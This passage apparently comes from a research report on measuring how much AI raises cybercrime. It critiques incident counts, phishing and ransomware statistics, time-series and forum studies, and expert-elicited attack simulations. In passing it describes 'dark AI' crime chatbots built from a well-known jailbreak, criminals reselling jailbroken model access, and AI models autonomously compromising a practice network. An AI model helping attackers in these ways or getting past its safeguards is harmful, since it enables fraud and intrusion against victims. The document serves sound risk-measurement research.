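This may be why security firms and AI companies give such different impressions. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, concluded that 2025 "was not a breakout year for AI-driven cyber operations" and that most malicious use it observed was at an early stage. Hundreds of hackers could have been writing malware with Claude that year, since working code shows little sign of who or what wrote it.

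### Databases built from published cases

Journalists write about crimes that are large, strange or new. In 2023 a crime was news simply because it involved AI, but that may not be true in 2027. Databases that depend on published reports will therefore miss routine crimes. They will also miss crimes whose victims kept quiet.

*AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026) examines 167 documented cases of fraud with AI or deepfakes worldwide from 2019 to 2025. The FBI received over a hundred times as many AI-related complaints in 2025 alone. The study found a sharp rise after 2022, when generative AI tools became widely available. Fraudsters surely started using these tools then, but reporters and the police also started looking for AI at that time, and the 167 cases don't show how much each change contributed to the rise.

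Counting entries can also mislead because a single entry can cover many cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents with AI-written summaries. Its entry *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* treats Anthropic's whole study as one incident, so 832 banned accounts count the same as one cloned voice. The summary also attributes major hacks in the cryptocurrency sector to AI, which the study doesn't discuss.

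### Complaints and victim surveys

Cybercrimes tend to enter police records when victims realise what has happened, know where to complain and think it worth the trouble. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for the research organisation GovAI, reviews 27 estimates of the cost of cybercrime. It cites a former head of the FBI's complaint center, who estimated that 10% to 12% of American cybercrime victims reported to the center in 2016, though the basis for that estimate is unclear. Britain's National Crime Agency estimates a reporting rate of about 14%. The rate for businesses seems to be between 10% and 18%.

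Estimates of total losses depend heavily on the assumed reporting rate. Americans and others reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. Lukosiute and colleagues scale this up to the world economy and get about $630 billion if victims report 10% of losses, and $70 billion if they report 90%. People with large losses may also be more likely to complain, in which case multiplying reported losses by ten exaggerates the total.

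Victimisation surveys avoid this problem by asking a random sample of people or businesses whether anyone has attacked them. In the British government's 2025 survey of 2,180 businesses, 43% had experienced a breach or attack in the past year, and 16% of those, only about 150 businesses, had suffered a consequence such as stolen money. By the formula for trial sizes, detecting a 20% rise in the share of businesses harmed would require surveying around 5,800 businesses each year. Detecting a 20% rise in costs would require more, because losses vary widely.

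Surveys miss victims who never noticed the crime. They can also rarely establish whether the offender used AI, though this matters less than it might seem because a misuse rate counts all acts of a given kind, with or without AI.

The 27 estimates range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. One of the highest, $22.5 trillion, or about a fifth of the world economy, comes from a 2018 RAND model that extrapolated from about 900 incidents serious enough to enter a commercial database. RAND was estimating how much was at risk, not how much criminals took.

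Lukosiute and colleagues combine two victim surveys with figures for security spending to estimate a total of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20% increase from AI would add $100 billion, enough to cross a damage threshold that some companies cite. They conclude that the data are too incomplete to detect such increases directly. The existing surveys are too small, and reporting habits and definitions of crime change over time. The wide interval alone would not rule out measuring a change, because errors that stay the same each year cancel out.

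### Tracing a 389% rise in ransomware victims

Security firms also publish counts, which others reuse with less and less context. OECD's *AI-Driven Cybercrime Causes 389% Surge in Ransomware Victims* is another AI-written entry in the incident monitor, which carries a warning that its contents are not the OECD's official views. It attributes the surge to criminals' use of AI tools such as WormGPT.

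The number comes from Fortinet, which sells security products. Its press release, which Seals (2026) reprinted for a trade journal as *The Fortinet 2026 Global Threat Landscape Report Reveals a Surge*, states only that the availability of such tools "contributed to" the rise, and does not measure how much. The monitor's headline presents this contributing factor as the cause. The full report, *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (Torres, Santos and Manky, 2026), is even more cautious about ransomware. It mentions a prototype called PromptLock that nobody had used in a real attack, and describes the current scale of ransomware as "still driven by automation + playbooks".

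Torres and colleagues measured the number of ransomware victims Fortinet identified, which rose from about 1,600 in 2024 to 7,831 in 2025. They did not measure how many of the attackers used AI.

The 2024 figure is also doubtful. Fortinet's *Global Threat Landscape Report 2025* (2025) refers to "1,638 identified victims used in our analysis", which sounds like a sample. *Worldwide Ransomware, 2024* (2025), from the American intelligence center CTIIC, counted 5,289 attacks that year. Fortinet's 7,831 would be a 48% rise from that number.

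Other firms also found much smaller increases. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* and BlackFog (2026) counted victims on leak sites, where gangs name the companies they claim to have attacked. Comparitech's *Ransomware attacks and trends from 2025* gives a total of recorded attacks.

| Count | Victims or attacks in 2025 | Rise from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Torres and colleagues | 7,831 | 389% |
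| Comparitech | over 7,400 | about 32% |
| BlackFog | 7,079 | 37% |
| Check Point Research (third quarter only) | 1,592 | 25% |
| Sadayappan and colleagues (leak-site posts) | – | almost 50% |

Check Point Research found 1,270 victims in the third quarter of 2024 alone, more than three quarters of Fortinet's figure for the whole year. Most of the 389% increase therefore probably comes from a change in the share of victims Fortinet counted.

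Even a rise of 30% to 50% may overstate the growth in attacks. Gangs usually post only the victims who refuse to pay, and Sadayappan and colleagues note that payment rates have been falling. If 40% of 1,000 victims pay, 600 appear on leak sites. If only 25% of 1,000 victims pay the next year, 750 appear, a 25% rise even though the number of attacks hasn't changed. Some gangs also invent victims or repost old ones. Comparitech lists only about 1,100 of its 7,400 attacks as confirmed.

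### Estimating the cases that nobody recorded

The overlap between two lists of the same kind of crime can give an estimate of how many cases both missed. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

Suppose the police list 200 AI-assisted frauds and a group of banks lists 150, with 30 on both lists. The banks found 30 of the police's 200 cases, or 15%. If they also found 15% of all cases, their 150 imply a total of 1,000:

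estimated total = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

Together the two lists contain 320 different cases, so about 680 would be missing from both. Because only 30 cases appear on both lists, the 95% confidence interval for the total is wide, from roughly 700 to 1,250.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. Sharing intelligence breaks this assumption. If the police pass their cases to the banks and the overlap rises to 60 while the lists stay the same length, the estimate falls to 500. An increase in information sharing could therefore be mistaken for a fall in fraud, even though the number of frauds hasn't changed.

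Cybersecurity organizations commonly share information. Anthropic contributed some of its results to Verizon's yearly report on data breaches and regularly passes technical details to partners in industry and government. CTIIC relies partly on security firms' information about leak sites, so its list isn't independent of theirs. Comparing two firms' leak-site lists would mostly show how thoroughly each firm had read the same websites. Both lists would omit victims who paid quickly, and so would the formula's estimate.

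Lists can also overlap too little. If an AI company bans a fraudster before he reaches any victims, the police never hear of him. Analysts undercount the overlap when they fail to recognise that two entries concern one case, which is likely when companies remove names before publishing. An overlap of 15 instead of 30 would double the estimate to 2,000.

With a third list, researchers can estimate how strongly pairs of lists depend on each other, but they still have to make an assumption about cases missing from all three. A capture-recapture total for AI misuse is therefore best treated as a rough figure, and whether it is likely too high or too low depends on how the lists were compiled.

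### What a usable record contains

Most existing records leave out information that somebody had at the time and could have written down cheaply. The most useful fields are these.

| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Dates of the act, its discovery and its entry in the record | Separating a rise in crime from a backlog |
| Type of act, place and kind of victim | Matching cases to one stated misuse rate |
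| Coded identifiers for the actor, operation and victim | Removing duplicates and comparing lists |
| Outcome, including failed and blocked attempts | Telling more attempts from better ones |
| AI use: yes, no or unknown, with the evidence | Comparing cases with and without AI |
| Model, safeguards, and what the AI did by itself | Distinguishing advice from an autonomous attack |
| The actor's earlier methods and skill, if known | Judging what would have happened without AI |
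| How someone found the case, and with which version of the detection tools | Correcting for better detection |
| Loss, and whether anyone verified it | Leaving out invented victims and recovered money |
| Original source of the information | Finding lists that copied each other |

Failed attempts matter because AI may change how often people try. If AI doubles attempts but makes each one less likely to work, as in one of the first section's examples, a record of successes alone shows the same rise as it would if offenders had become more skilled. Banks and email providers block many attempts, so they already have some data on failures.

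A record also needs a denominator, the number of people, accounts or transactions that could have produced a case. If a company bans 300 accounts one year and 450 the next, while its users grow from 10 million to 20 million, bans per million users have fallen from 30 to 22.5. The company should also state how many accounts it reviewed, since it can find misuse only in the accounts it checks.

Companies could measure detection by having testers imitate misuse on accounts that the investigators don't know about. If the investigators catch 30 of 100 test accounts in one year and 45 of 100 in the next, detection has risen about 1.5-fold. Dividing a 2.7-fold rise in recorded cases by 1.5 would then suggest a 1.8-fold rise in actual misuse. With so few test accounts, uncertainty about detection alone means the actual rise could be anywhere from about 1.2-fold to 2.6-fold. The correction also works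 only if the testers behave like real offenders.

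## Estimating AI's effect from changes in incident counts

Once a record of incidents covers several years, the simplest way to look for AI's effect is to compare the counts before and after people got access to it. This comparison is easy to make, but it is hard to estimate what the later count would have been without AI.

### A 1,265% rise in phishing

In October 2023, SlashNext (2023), a company that sells protection against phishing, announced that malicious phishing emails had risen by 1,265% (to almost 14 times as many) since the last quarter of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The company's chief executive said the timing was "not a coincidence".

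SlashNext's phishing data cover October 2022 to September 2023, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so only two of the twelve months precede its release. Two months are too few to show whether phishing was already rising. SlashNext's announcement also gives no figure for how many of the emails criminals wrote with AI.

Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext’s 2023 report on phishing* (2023) points out that SlashNext also did not disclose how many emails it examined, so its counts cannot be converted into a rate. The company detected an average of 31,000 attacks a day, which would be about nine per million emails if it examined 1% of the world's email. If by the end of the year it was scanning three times as many emails and its filters were catching twice the share of phishing, those changes alone would have raised its count sixfold. Only a 2.3-fold increase would then reflect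 more phishing.

Other counts from the same period differ on whether phishing rose or fell. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, counts phishing sites, the fake web pages that phishing emails link to. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2022* gives 1,350,037 for SlashNext's starting quarter, and its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2023* gives 999,956 for the final one, which is a fall. But APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2023* gives only 888,585 for the starting quarter, which would make the change a rise. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* shows a drop between the summer and autumn of 2023. KnowBe4's *Phishing Attacks Surge By 173% In Q3, 2023* cites the security firm Vade's count of phishing emails, which rose sharply in a quarter when APWG's count of sites fell by 22%.

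| Count | Unit | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlashNext | Emails | Q4 2022 to Q3 2023 | +1,265% |
| APWG, first figure for Q4 2022 | Sites | Q4 2022 to Q3 2023 | −26% |
| APWG, later figure for Q4 2022 | Sites | Q4 2022 to Q3 2023 | +13% |
| Vade, in KnowBe4 | Emails | Q2 to Q3 2023 | +173% |
| Cybercrime Information Center | Attacks | May–July to August–October 2023 | −20% |

These figures are compatible with SlashNext's, because criminals can send more emails for each site they build. But they show that the reported trend depends heavily on what a company counts and where its data come from.

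Confounders can also hide an increase. APWG attributes part of the 2023 decline in phishing to the closure of Freenom, a service phishers had used for years to get free web addresses. If AI increased phishing in the same months, the two effects would have partly cancelled out.

Comparing over a longer period has the same problem. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives 1,069,681 attacks, 16% fewer than in the third quarter of 2022, the last full quarter before ChatGPT. SlashNext's reasoning would imply that ChatGPT reduced phishing. More likely, some fraud has moved to other channels, since phishing by text message grew by 40% in one quarter of 2026. Email systems also sometimes stop people from forwarding suspicious messages to APWG, which lowers its count.

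### Separating a jump from a trend

An interrupted time series improves on the plain comparison by using the earlier trend. Researchers fit a line to the counts before an event, extend it past the event, and treat the extension as the counterfactual. The usual equation is:

count in week t = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × A + β₃ × s + error

Here t is the number of weeks since the data began. A is 0 before the event and 1 after it, and s is the number of weeks since the event (0 before it). The error is the difference between the observed value and the fitted lines.

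Hughes and colleagues mention a study that fits this equation to two public databases to compare reports of online abuse before and after ChatGPT's release. AbuseIPDB collects reports of internet addresses that people or security systems have caught hacking or sending spam, and the study covers 464 million reports from January 2022 to October 2023. Chainabuse collects complaints about cryptocurrency fraud, and the study covers 281,115 of them from January 2021 to October 2023.

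| Term | Meaning | Address reports | Crypto-scam reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Weekly count at the start | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| β₁ | Weekly growth before ChatGPT | 14,110 | 4.2 |
| β₂ | Jump at the release | 1,120,000 | 722 |
| β₃ | Change in weekly growth afterwards | −16,670 | 10.2 |

A jump means little until one compares it with the level that the earlier trend would have reached. For address reports, ChatGPT arrived about 48 weeks into the data:

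expected count = 3,931,000 + 48 × 14,110 ≈ 4.6 million

jump = 1.12 million / 4.6 million ≈ 24%

The 95% confidence interval for the jump runs from 625,000 to 1.61 million reports a week, or from 14% to 35% above trend. For crypto scams the release came at about week 100:

expected count = 529 + 100 × 4.2 ≈ 950

jump = 722 / 950 ≈ 76%

The interval here runs from 416 to 1,028 reports a week, or from 44% to 108%.

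The effect of the last term accumulates each week. The researchers call the decline of 16,670 address reports a week trivial next to a jump of 1.12 million, but after 47 weeks, when the data end, it has removed about 783,000 of the 1.12 million, and the count is only about 6% above the extended trend. The decline is uncertain and could be zero. In the crypto series, the gap above the old trend widens from 722 to about 1,180 reports a week, by which time there are twice as many reports as the old trend would have given.

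The published coefficients can be checked, because the fitted counts from a regression like this should add up to the total in the data. For address reports they come to about 470 million, close enough to the actual 464 million. For crypto scams they come to only about 164,000, but the dataset has 281,115. Either the regression left out many reports or one of the published numbers is wrong, so the 76% deserves less trust than a p-value below 0.001 would normally justify.

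### Whether ChatGPT caused the jump

Even if both jumps are real, they came very early. The equation puts all of β₂ in the first week after the release, when few criminals can have learned to use ChatGPT. In the forum discussions that Hughes and colleagues followed, talk of jailbreaks and of reselling access to OpenAI's models increased only a few months later. AI's effect would probably appear mainly as faster growth, which β₃ measures, but β₃ is negative for address reports.

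The equation is also poor at dating a change. Suppose a weekly count stays at 100 for 44 weeks, rises to 130 four weeks before ChatGPT's release, and stays at 130 for the following year. Although nothing changes at the release, the equation fitted to these counts gives a jump of about 20 there, with rising counts before it and slower growth after it. The estimates for the address reports have the same signs, so an event in early November 2022 could have produced them.

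The collapse of FTX could also explain a change in reported cryptocurrency fraud. FTX, then one of the largest exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT came out. Its customers were suddenly looking for lost money, which makes people easy targets for fraudsters who offer to recover it. Other investors may have looked harder at where their own money had gone and reported frauds they would otherwise have missed. The collapse could instead have reduced fraud by driving people out of cryptocurrency. The data can't separate these effects from ChatGPT's.

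Seasonality is another problem because ChatGPT was released in the weeks before Christmas, when people shop online more than usual. The address data run from January 2022 to October 2023, so they include only one December, right after the release. One December is not enough to determine whether counts rise every year at that time, whichever statistical model is used.

Changes in reporting can also raise the count. Security systems can send reports to AbuseIPDB automatically, so one large company can add many reports in a week by connecting its network. If the number of connected systems rose from 10,000 to 12,400 and attacks stayed the same, the count would rise by 24%. Chainabuse works with partner organisations, and a new partner that forwarded its customers' complaints would also raise the count there. In both databases, the detection probability may have changed along with the number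 of crimes, and the equation doesn't include it.

### What the robustness checks settle

Counts in neighbouring weeks tend to resemble each other, a property called autocorrelation. If one week is unusually high, the next probably will be too, so a second high week adds less evidence than it would if the weeks were independent. An ordinary regression assumes they are independent and gives intervals that are too narrow. In the address series, about 60% of each week's deviation carries over to the next. As a rule of thumb, 95 such weeks contain about as much information as 24 independent ones.

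The researchers therefore refitted both series with an ARIMA model, which accounts for autocorrelation. The interval for the jump in address reports widened to between 518,000 and 1.72 million, but it was still well above zero, so autocorrelation is unlikely to explain the jump.

They also added the price of Bitcoin to the crypto model, reasoning that high prices attract investors and thieves. With that change, the estimated jump was 700 reports a week, with an interval from 58 to 1,342. The jump is statistically significant, but the interval runs from a rise of a few per cent to much more than a doubling. The growth after the release was no longer significant (p = 0.26), so the finding that crypto scams kept rising faster depends on leaving the Bitcoin price out.

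Neither check deals with the main objections. Bitcoin's price can stand in for general market sentiment, but it doesn't measure how many FTX customers were looking for help or how many partners were sending complaints to Chainabuse. ARIMA corrects the width of the interval but can't show why the count changed. The researchers advise caution about causality because observational data often leave out confounders. The study most lacks a comparison series, a count affected by the same reporting habits and season but not by ChatGPT.

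### What criminals wrote about AI

Another way to test whether AI caused a change in incident counts is to look for signs that offenders were using it at the time. Hughes and colleagues searched their collection of underground posts for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having AI write a program from plain instructions). They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and December 2025, sorted them by topic with software, and read 3,203 of them closely.

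Hughes and colleagues found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption. Sellers advertised "dark AI" chatbots, supposedly built for crime, but buyers seldom described doing anything useful with them. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was an unrestricted chatbot that anyone could reproduce with a well-known jailbreak. The researchers found no credible account of someone using AI to discover a new vulnerability, and almost no discussion of AI agents running botnets (networks of hijacked computers) or moving stolen money.

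The exceptions were businesses that already depended on automation, such as advertising websites, social media bots and romance scams. One seller of fake romantic content described answering customers with a cloned voice and, in a few cases, a live deepfake video call. Competition limited the gains even in these businesses. Each page or message earned less as more people entered the market, and some romance scammers complained that their victims now preferred chatbots. A change of this kind would lower the misuse rate.

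The study now extends to July 2026. From January 2026, forum members started using Claude for coding in large numbers, as ordinary programmers did, mostly to write the routine software that an illegal business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and others finished projects with AI but couldn't make money from them. Hughes and colleagues describe AI coding as a new baseline for these communities that has not brought a matching rise in profits.

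A second study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), also supports the view that adoption has been slow and uneven. It analysed 373,024 posts and comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark web forum, from 2018 to January 2026. Mentions of AI rose about 20-fold after ChatGPT's release, from 1.4 a month to 29. But AI came up in only 0.3% of posts and comments over the whole period, and 62% of the mentions were in a single community, on hacking.

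The communities closest to carrying out fraud hardly mentioned AI. The one on attacking banks contained three mentions, the first in May 2024, and the one on laundering money contained five, the first in February 2025. At the forum's average rate, they would have contained about 19 and 34 mentions. Even in the hacking community, AI appears in only about 1% of posts and comments, so Sundriyal and colleagues overstate its presence when they write that it "saturates" the communities where people share knowledge.

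### What forum talk can miss

People who use AI don't always say so. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in a fraud email has no more reason to mention it than to mention using a spellchecker. Hughes and colleagues also accept that many offenders may have moved to Telegram, Discord or YouTube. The forums they studied provide little evidence about corporate fraud with cloned voices or deepfakes, which members mostly knew about from the news.

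The amount of discussion is also hard to interpret. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that this may show success, because people stop asking questions once a method works. By the same logic, silence about botnets could mean that someone has found a method that works. Hughes and colleagues again respond that someone would be selling such a method. This argument is reasonable for small-time criminals, who make part of their living by selling to each other, but weaker for a gang that keeps its tools to itself.

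Estimates of AI discussion also depend on how threads are selected. The topic software did not assign a topic to 43.7% of the threads on six boards devoted to AI, so its monthly counts of AI discussion are too low. Hughes and colleagues also used a language model to find threads about vibe coding. About 80% of the threads it selected were relevant, but on their own they would have given what the researchers call a "wholly misleading" impression, because they left out more common uses of AI that the model had not been told to look for. Random samples revealed those uses.

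### Whether the two findings conflict

Reported abuse rose after ChatGPT's release, while the forum study found little change in how most cybercriminals work. Both findings can be true, because the forum study doesn't count crimes and so can't rule out a 24% rise in attacks. AI could also increase the volume of crude, automated abuse without making anyone more skilled, and the forum study found most of AI's influence in that kind of business.

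They do conflict over the explanation for the address reports. An internet address is typically reported to AbuseIPDB because a program on it has been guessing passwords or sending spam, and criminals automated that work long before ChatGPT. If AI had added more than a million reports a week by December 2022, some trace of the method should have appeared on the forums over the next three years. A change in reporting, or some other event that autumn, seems a more likely cause.

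The crypto series is less clear. Hughes and colleagues found people using AI to make logos and marketing copy for fraudulent cryptocurrency projects, and using bots to talk up the value of coins. AI may well have contributed to the later growth in complaints, but it is much less likely to have caused a 76% jump within weeks, especially since FTX collapsed in the same month.

### Comparisons that would give a better answer

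Economists and epidemiologists have several study designs for separating the effect of one cause from the effects of other changes. Few researchers, if any, seem to have used them to study AI's effect on crime or abuse. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommended natural experiments, in which circumstances rather than researchers decide who gets access to AI, but they were talking about studies of people's performance.

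*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in a series that AI could have affected with the change over the same period in one that it could not. For counts, the calculation is easiest as a ratio:

effect of AI = (affected count after / before) ÷ (comparison count after / before)

Suppose crypto-scam complaints on a website rise to 1.76 times their expected level, while complaints there about burglars stealing devices that hold cryptocurrency rise to 1.5 times theirs. ChatGPT doesn't help burglars steal devices, so the rise in burglary complaints probably reflects more people using the website. Dividing 1.76 by 1.5 leaves 1.17, a 17% increase that AI might explain.

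The method assumes that without AI the two series would have risen in proportion. Researchers can check whether they did in earlier years, though that doesn't prove they would have continued to. FTX's collapse would break the assumption if it led to more scams but not more burglaries. The assumption would also fail if thieves gave up burglary for AI-assisted scams, because the comparison count would fall and AI's effect would look larger than it was.

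Researchers could apply the same idea to the address reports without collecting new data, if the reports can be separated by type. Hughes and colleagues saw almost no use of AI in denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic. If reports of those attacks also jumped by 24% in December 2022, ChatGPT would be a poor explanation for the jump in the total. If only reports of phishing and spam rose, the case that AI caused the jump would be much stronger.

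Email providers could also compare the growth of phishing in different languages. Before ChatGPT, many foreign criminals could manage English, but few could write convincing Finnish or Japanese. If AI increases phishing by removing that barrier, phishing should have risen faster in Finnish than in English. Providers would need to use filters of the same quality for both languages throughout, or they could mistake better detection of Finnish phishing for an increase in it.

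*Placebo dates* test whether the jump at the real release date is unusual. A researcher takes only the data from before ChatGPT's release, pretends that the release happened on an earlier date, such as in March 2022, and fits the same equation. Repeating this for 40 dates shows how often a jump appears without a release. If 12 of the 40 estimates are at least as large as the real one, a jump of that size is not unusual. The test needs a long history before the release. The crypto data have about 100 weeks, enough for a modest version of the test, but the address data have only 48.

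*Staggered access*, such as a launch in some regions before others, allows a fair comparison only if the order is unrelated to crime. The comparison would be biased if, for example, a company launched first in the countries with the most fraud. Researchers can also use cases where access was removed. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for most of April 2023 because of a dispute with the country's data protection authority. But Italian offenders could bypass the block with software that hides a user's location, and crime records usually give the victim's location, not the offender's.

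*Outages* avoid some of these difficulties, because they start without warning and cut everyone off at once. If criminals write a tenth of their phishing emails with a chatbot as they send them, phishing should fall by up to 10% while the chatbot is down. Suppose the number of emails in any few hours normally varies by about 20% around its expected level. By the formula for trial sizes, adapted to a single series, detecting a 10% fall with 80% power would take about 31 outages:

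(2.8 × 20 / 10)² ≈ 31

This calculation needs hourly counts, which email providers have but the police do not. It would also miss criminals who prepare their messages days in advance, switch to another company's model during the outage, or run an open-weight model on their own computers. Finding no fall in the counts would therefore not show that AI had no effect.

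## Simulating attacks with and without AI

Unlike incident counts, a simulation can cover unreleased models and attacks that have never happened, because researchers choose its input values. They estimate each factor of the misuse rate for a world without AI and for a world with it, then compare the two resulting rates. But most of the input values come from expert judgement, because nobody has measured them.

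The most detailed public example is a set of nine cyber models from the second paper by Murray and colleagues described earlier, in work led by the research group SaferAI. Each model estimates the yearly damage in dollars from one kind of attack.

### Choosing a scenario and splitting it into steps

A scenario combines an actor, a target and a type of attack. Murray and colleagues place actors on RAND's five-level scale, which runs from hobbyists to the most capable states.

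| Actor level | Attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing |
| 2 | Data theft and extortion |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals |
| 3 | Overwhelming a company's systems with traffic |
| 3 | Ransomware against a small company |
| 3 | Ransomware against a large company |
| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site |
| 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site |
| 5 | Espionage against governments and defence firms |

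The two pairs that differ only in the size of the target test whether AI lets the same attackers go after bigger victims.

The researchers then split each attack into steps, using the 14 broad categories in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. They keep a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. In some models, they count preparation under the number of attempts, since someone who doesn't finish preparing never makes an attempt.

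As with the chains of steps described earlier, the researchers multiply the chances of passing each step among attackers who have passed the ones before. Leaving out that condition gives the wrong answer. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of two steps 80% of the time, while the other half pass each step 20% of the time. Overall, 50% of attackers would pass either step, and 50% times 50% is 25%. But most attackers who reach the second step are skilled, so 68% of them pass it. The true chance of completing both steps is 34%:

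0.50 × 0.68 = 0.34

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each box represents a factor and each arrow shows that one factor affects the probabilities of another. In SaferAI's networks, arrows run from AI test scores to the attack steps and from there to yearly damage, so entering a higher score updates everything that depends on it.

The network also has rules for alternative ways to complete a step. If an attacker can try two independent ways into a building's computer network, one with a 30% chance of working and one with a 20% chance, the chance that at least one works is 44% (30% + 20%, minus the 6% chance that both work). If trying one rules out the other, the chance is at most 30%.

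These networks are simpler than real attacks. They leave out any route the researchers didn't think of, and every step either succeeds or fails, whereas a real intruder might get in but leave evidence that makes the next step harder.

### Setting the baseline

Murray and colleagues take their no-AI values mostly from published incident data and case studies, which have the gaps described earlier. Much of the data covers the past two or three years. They argue that AI was too weak to matter then, because GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks on one hacking benchmark in May 2024.

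That argument is weaker for phishing. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, AI models from 2024 wrote emails that got as many clicks as emails written by human experts. If criminals were already using such models, the phishing baseline includes some of AI's effect, so the estimated uplift is too small.

One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues tested whether such a review catches errors by giving one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the test involved only one person and doesn't show how small an error he would have noticed.

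### From benchmark scores to probabilities

The next task is to estimate how each factor changes when attackers have AI. Few trials have measured this, so experts infer it from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for finding them.

Experts assume that one of these tasks is the hardest an AI can reliably solve, then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that AI is to complete this step. Repeating this for five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a rough curve linking AI ability to the chance of success.

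In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had earlier asked experts to estimate AI's effect on a single step of an attack, in which a criminal group that has got into a large company's systems creates and installs malware. They told the experts that the group would succeed at this step 25% of the time without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. The experts estimated 30% to 35% with the models of early 2025, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the most advanced Cybench puzzles. If nothing else changed, the first range would make the whole attack 1.2 to 1.4 times as likely to succeed.

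These figures came from very few people. Seven experts answered every question in a two-hour online workshop, with 15 minutes for each puzzle. The researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question, and the remaining answers still differed widely.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts about the nine scenarios, and nine experts agreed to take part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed and revised their answers. The model of ransomware against small companies has ten factors, each with estimates at five levels of AI ability, so it required 50 sets of answers from each person.

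That took so much work that the nine experts estimated AI's effect in this scenario only. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The phishing estimates therefore depend on guessing how persuasive an AI is from how well it solves technical puzzles, which seems a poor guide.

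### How uncertainties multiply

A Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' ranges. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and records the result. After thousands of repetitions, the results show how likely different levels of damage are, according to the experts.

Take the first section's example of 1,000 actors who each make ten attempts with a 2% chance of success, which gives 200 successful acts a year. Suppose each of the three factors has a 90% chance of lying between half and double its best guess. If the factors are independent, the product is uncertain by about 3.3-fold either way:

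2^√3 ≈ 3.3

Multiplying the three highest values would give 8-fold, but independent factors are rarely all too low or all too high. If the factors are dependent, they are more likely to be off in the same direction, which widens the range.

| Correlation between each pair of factors | Uncertainty either way | 90% range for yearly acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3-fold | 60 to 660 |
| 0.5 | 5.5-fold | 37 to 1,090 |
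| 1 | 8-fold | 25 to 1,600 |

Dependence between the factors also raises the average number of acts, because draws in which every factor is high raise the average more than draws in which every factor is low reduce it. If each factor follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the average is about 260 acts when the factors are independent and 445 when they are fully dependent. The median is 200 in both cases.

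The factors in a misuse model probably depend on one another. When attacks become easier, more people are likely to attempt them, but Murray and colleagues say that their method doesn't yet include this link. Experts who overrate AI's effect on one factor may also overrate it on the others. Taking all the factors in each draw from the same expert preserves this correlation between an expert's estimates. If each factor came from a different expert, high and low estimates would partly cancel out and the final range would be too narrow.

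The ratio between the simulated worlds with and without AI can be more certain than either world's total. If a simulation assumes 1,000 actors when there are really 2,000, and AI doubles the number in either case, both totals are wrong by the same factor and the rate ratio is still right. But this works only if each draw uses the same baseline values in both worlds. Murray and colleagues calculate their error bars for AI's effect by dividing the range of results with AI by a single average baseline, so the error bars leave out uncertainty about the baseline.

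### Results for the nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations and advise against using the exact values for decisions. They assume that every attacker in a scenario uses AI, that safeguards don't stop them, and that defenders don't improve in response. The results are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

With AI at the level of October 2025, estimated damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the biggest increase was in phishing by amateurs. The researchers had left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference, so the proportion of seven in nine can't be generalized to all cyber risks.

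They also modelled a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and the estimated damage was higher still. AI models have since taken over a hardened practice network on their own, so these results may describe the AI of late 2026 better than the first set does.

The researchers calculated each factor's share of AI's effect by comparing the logarithms of the changes, which add up when the changes multiply. In the first section's example, where success rises 1.5-fold and the number of actors rises 1.2-fold, success accounts for 69% of the effect (ln 1.5 / ln 1.8). The factor with the largest share varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per actor.

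That last finding is surprising, given that an AI agent can work around the clock. Claude's explanations were attackers' limited infrastructure and the greater risk of getting caught. Both are real limits, but they seem unlikely to matter so much in every scenario.

The paired scenarios gave no clear sign that AI helps attackers move on to bigger targets. In the ransomware models, AI increased the number of attackers targeting small companies but added few targeting large ones. In the infrastructure models, AI added more attackers at large sites than at small ones, but successful attacks increased less at the large sites.

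### Why risk fell in two scenarios

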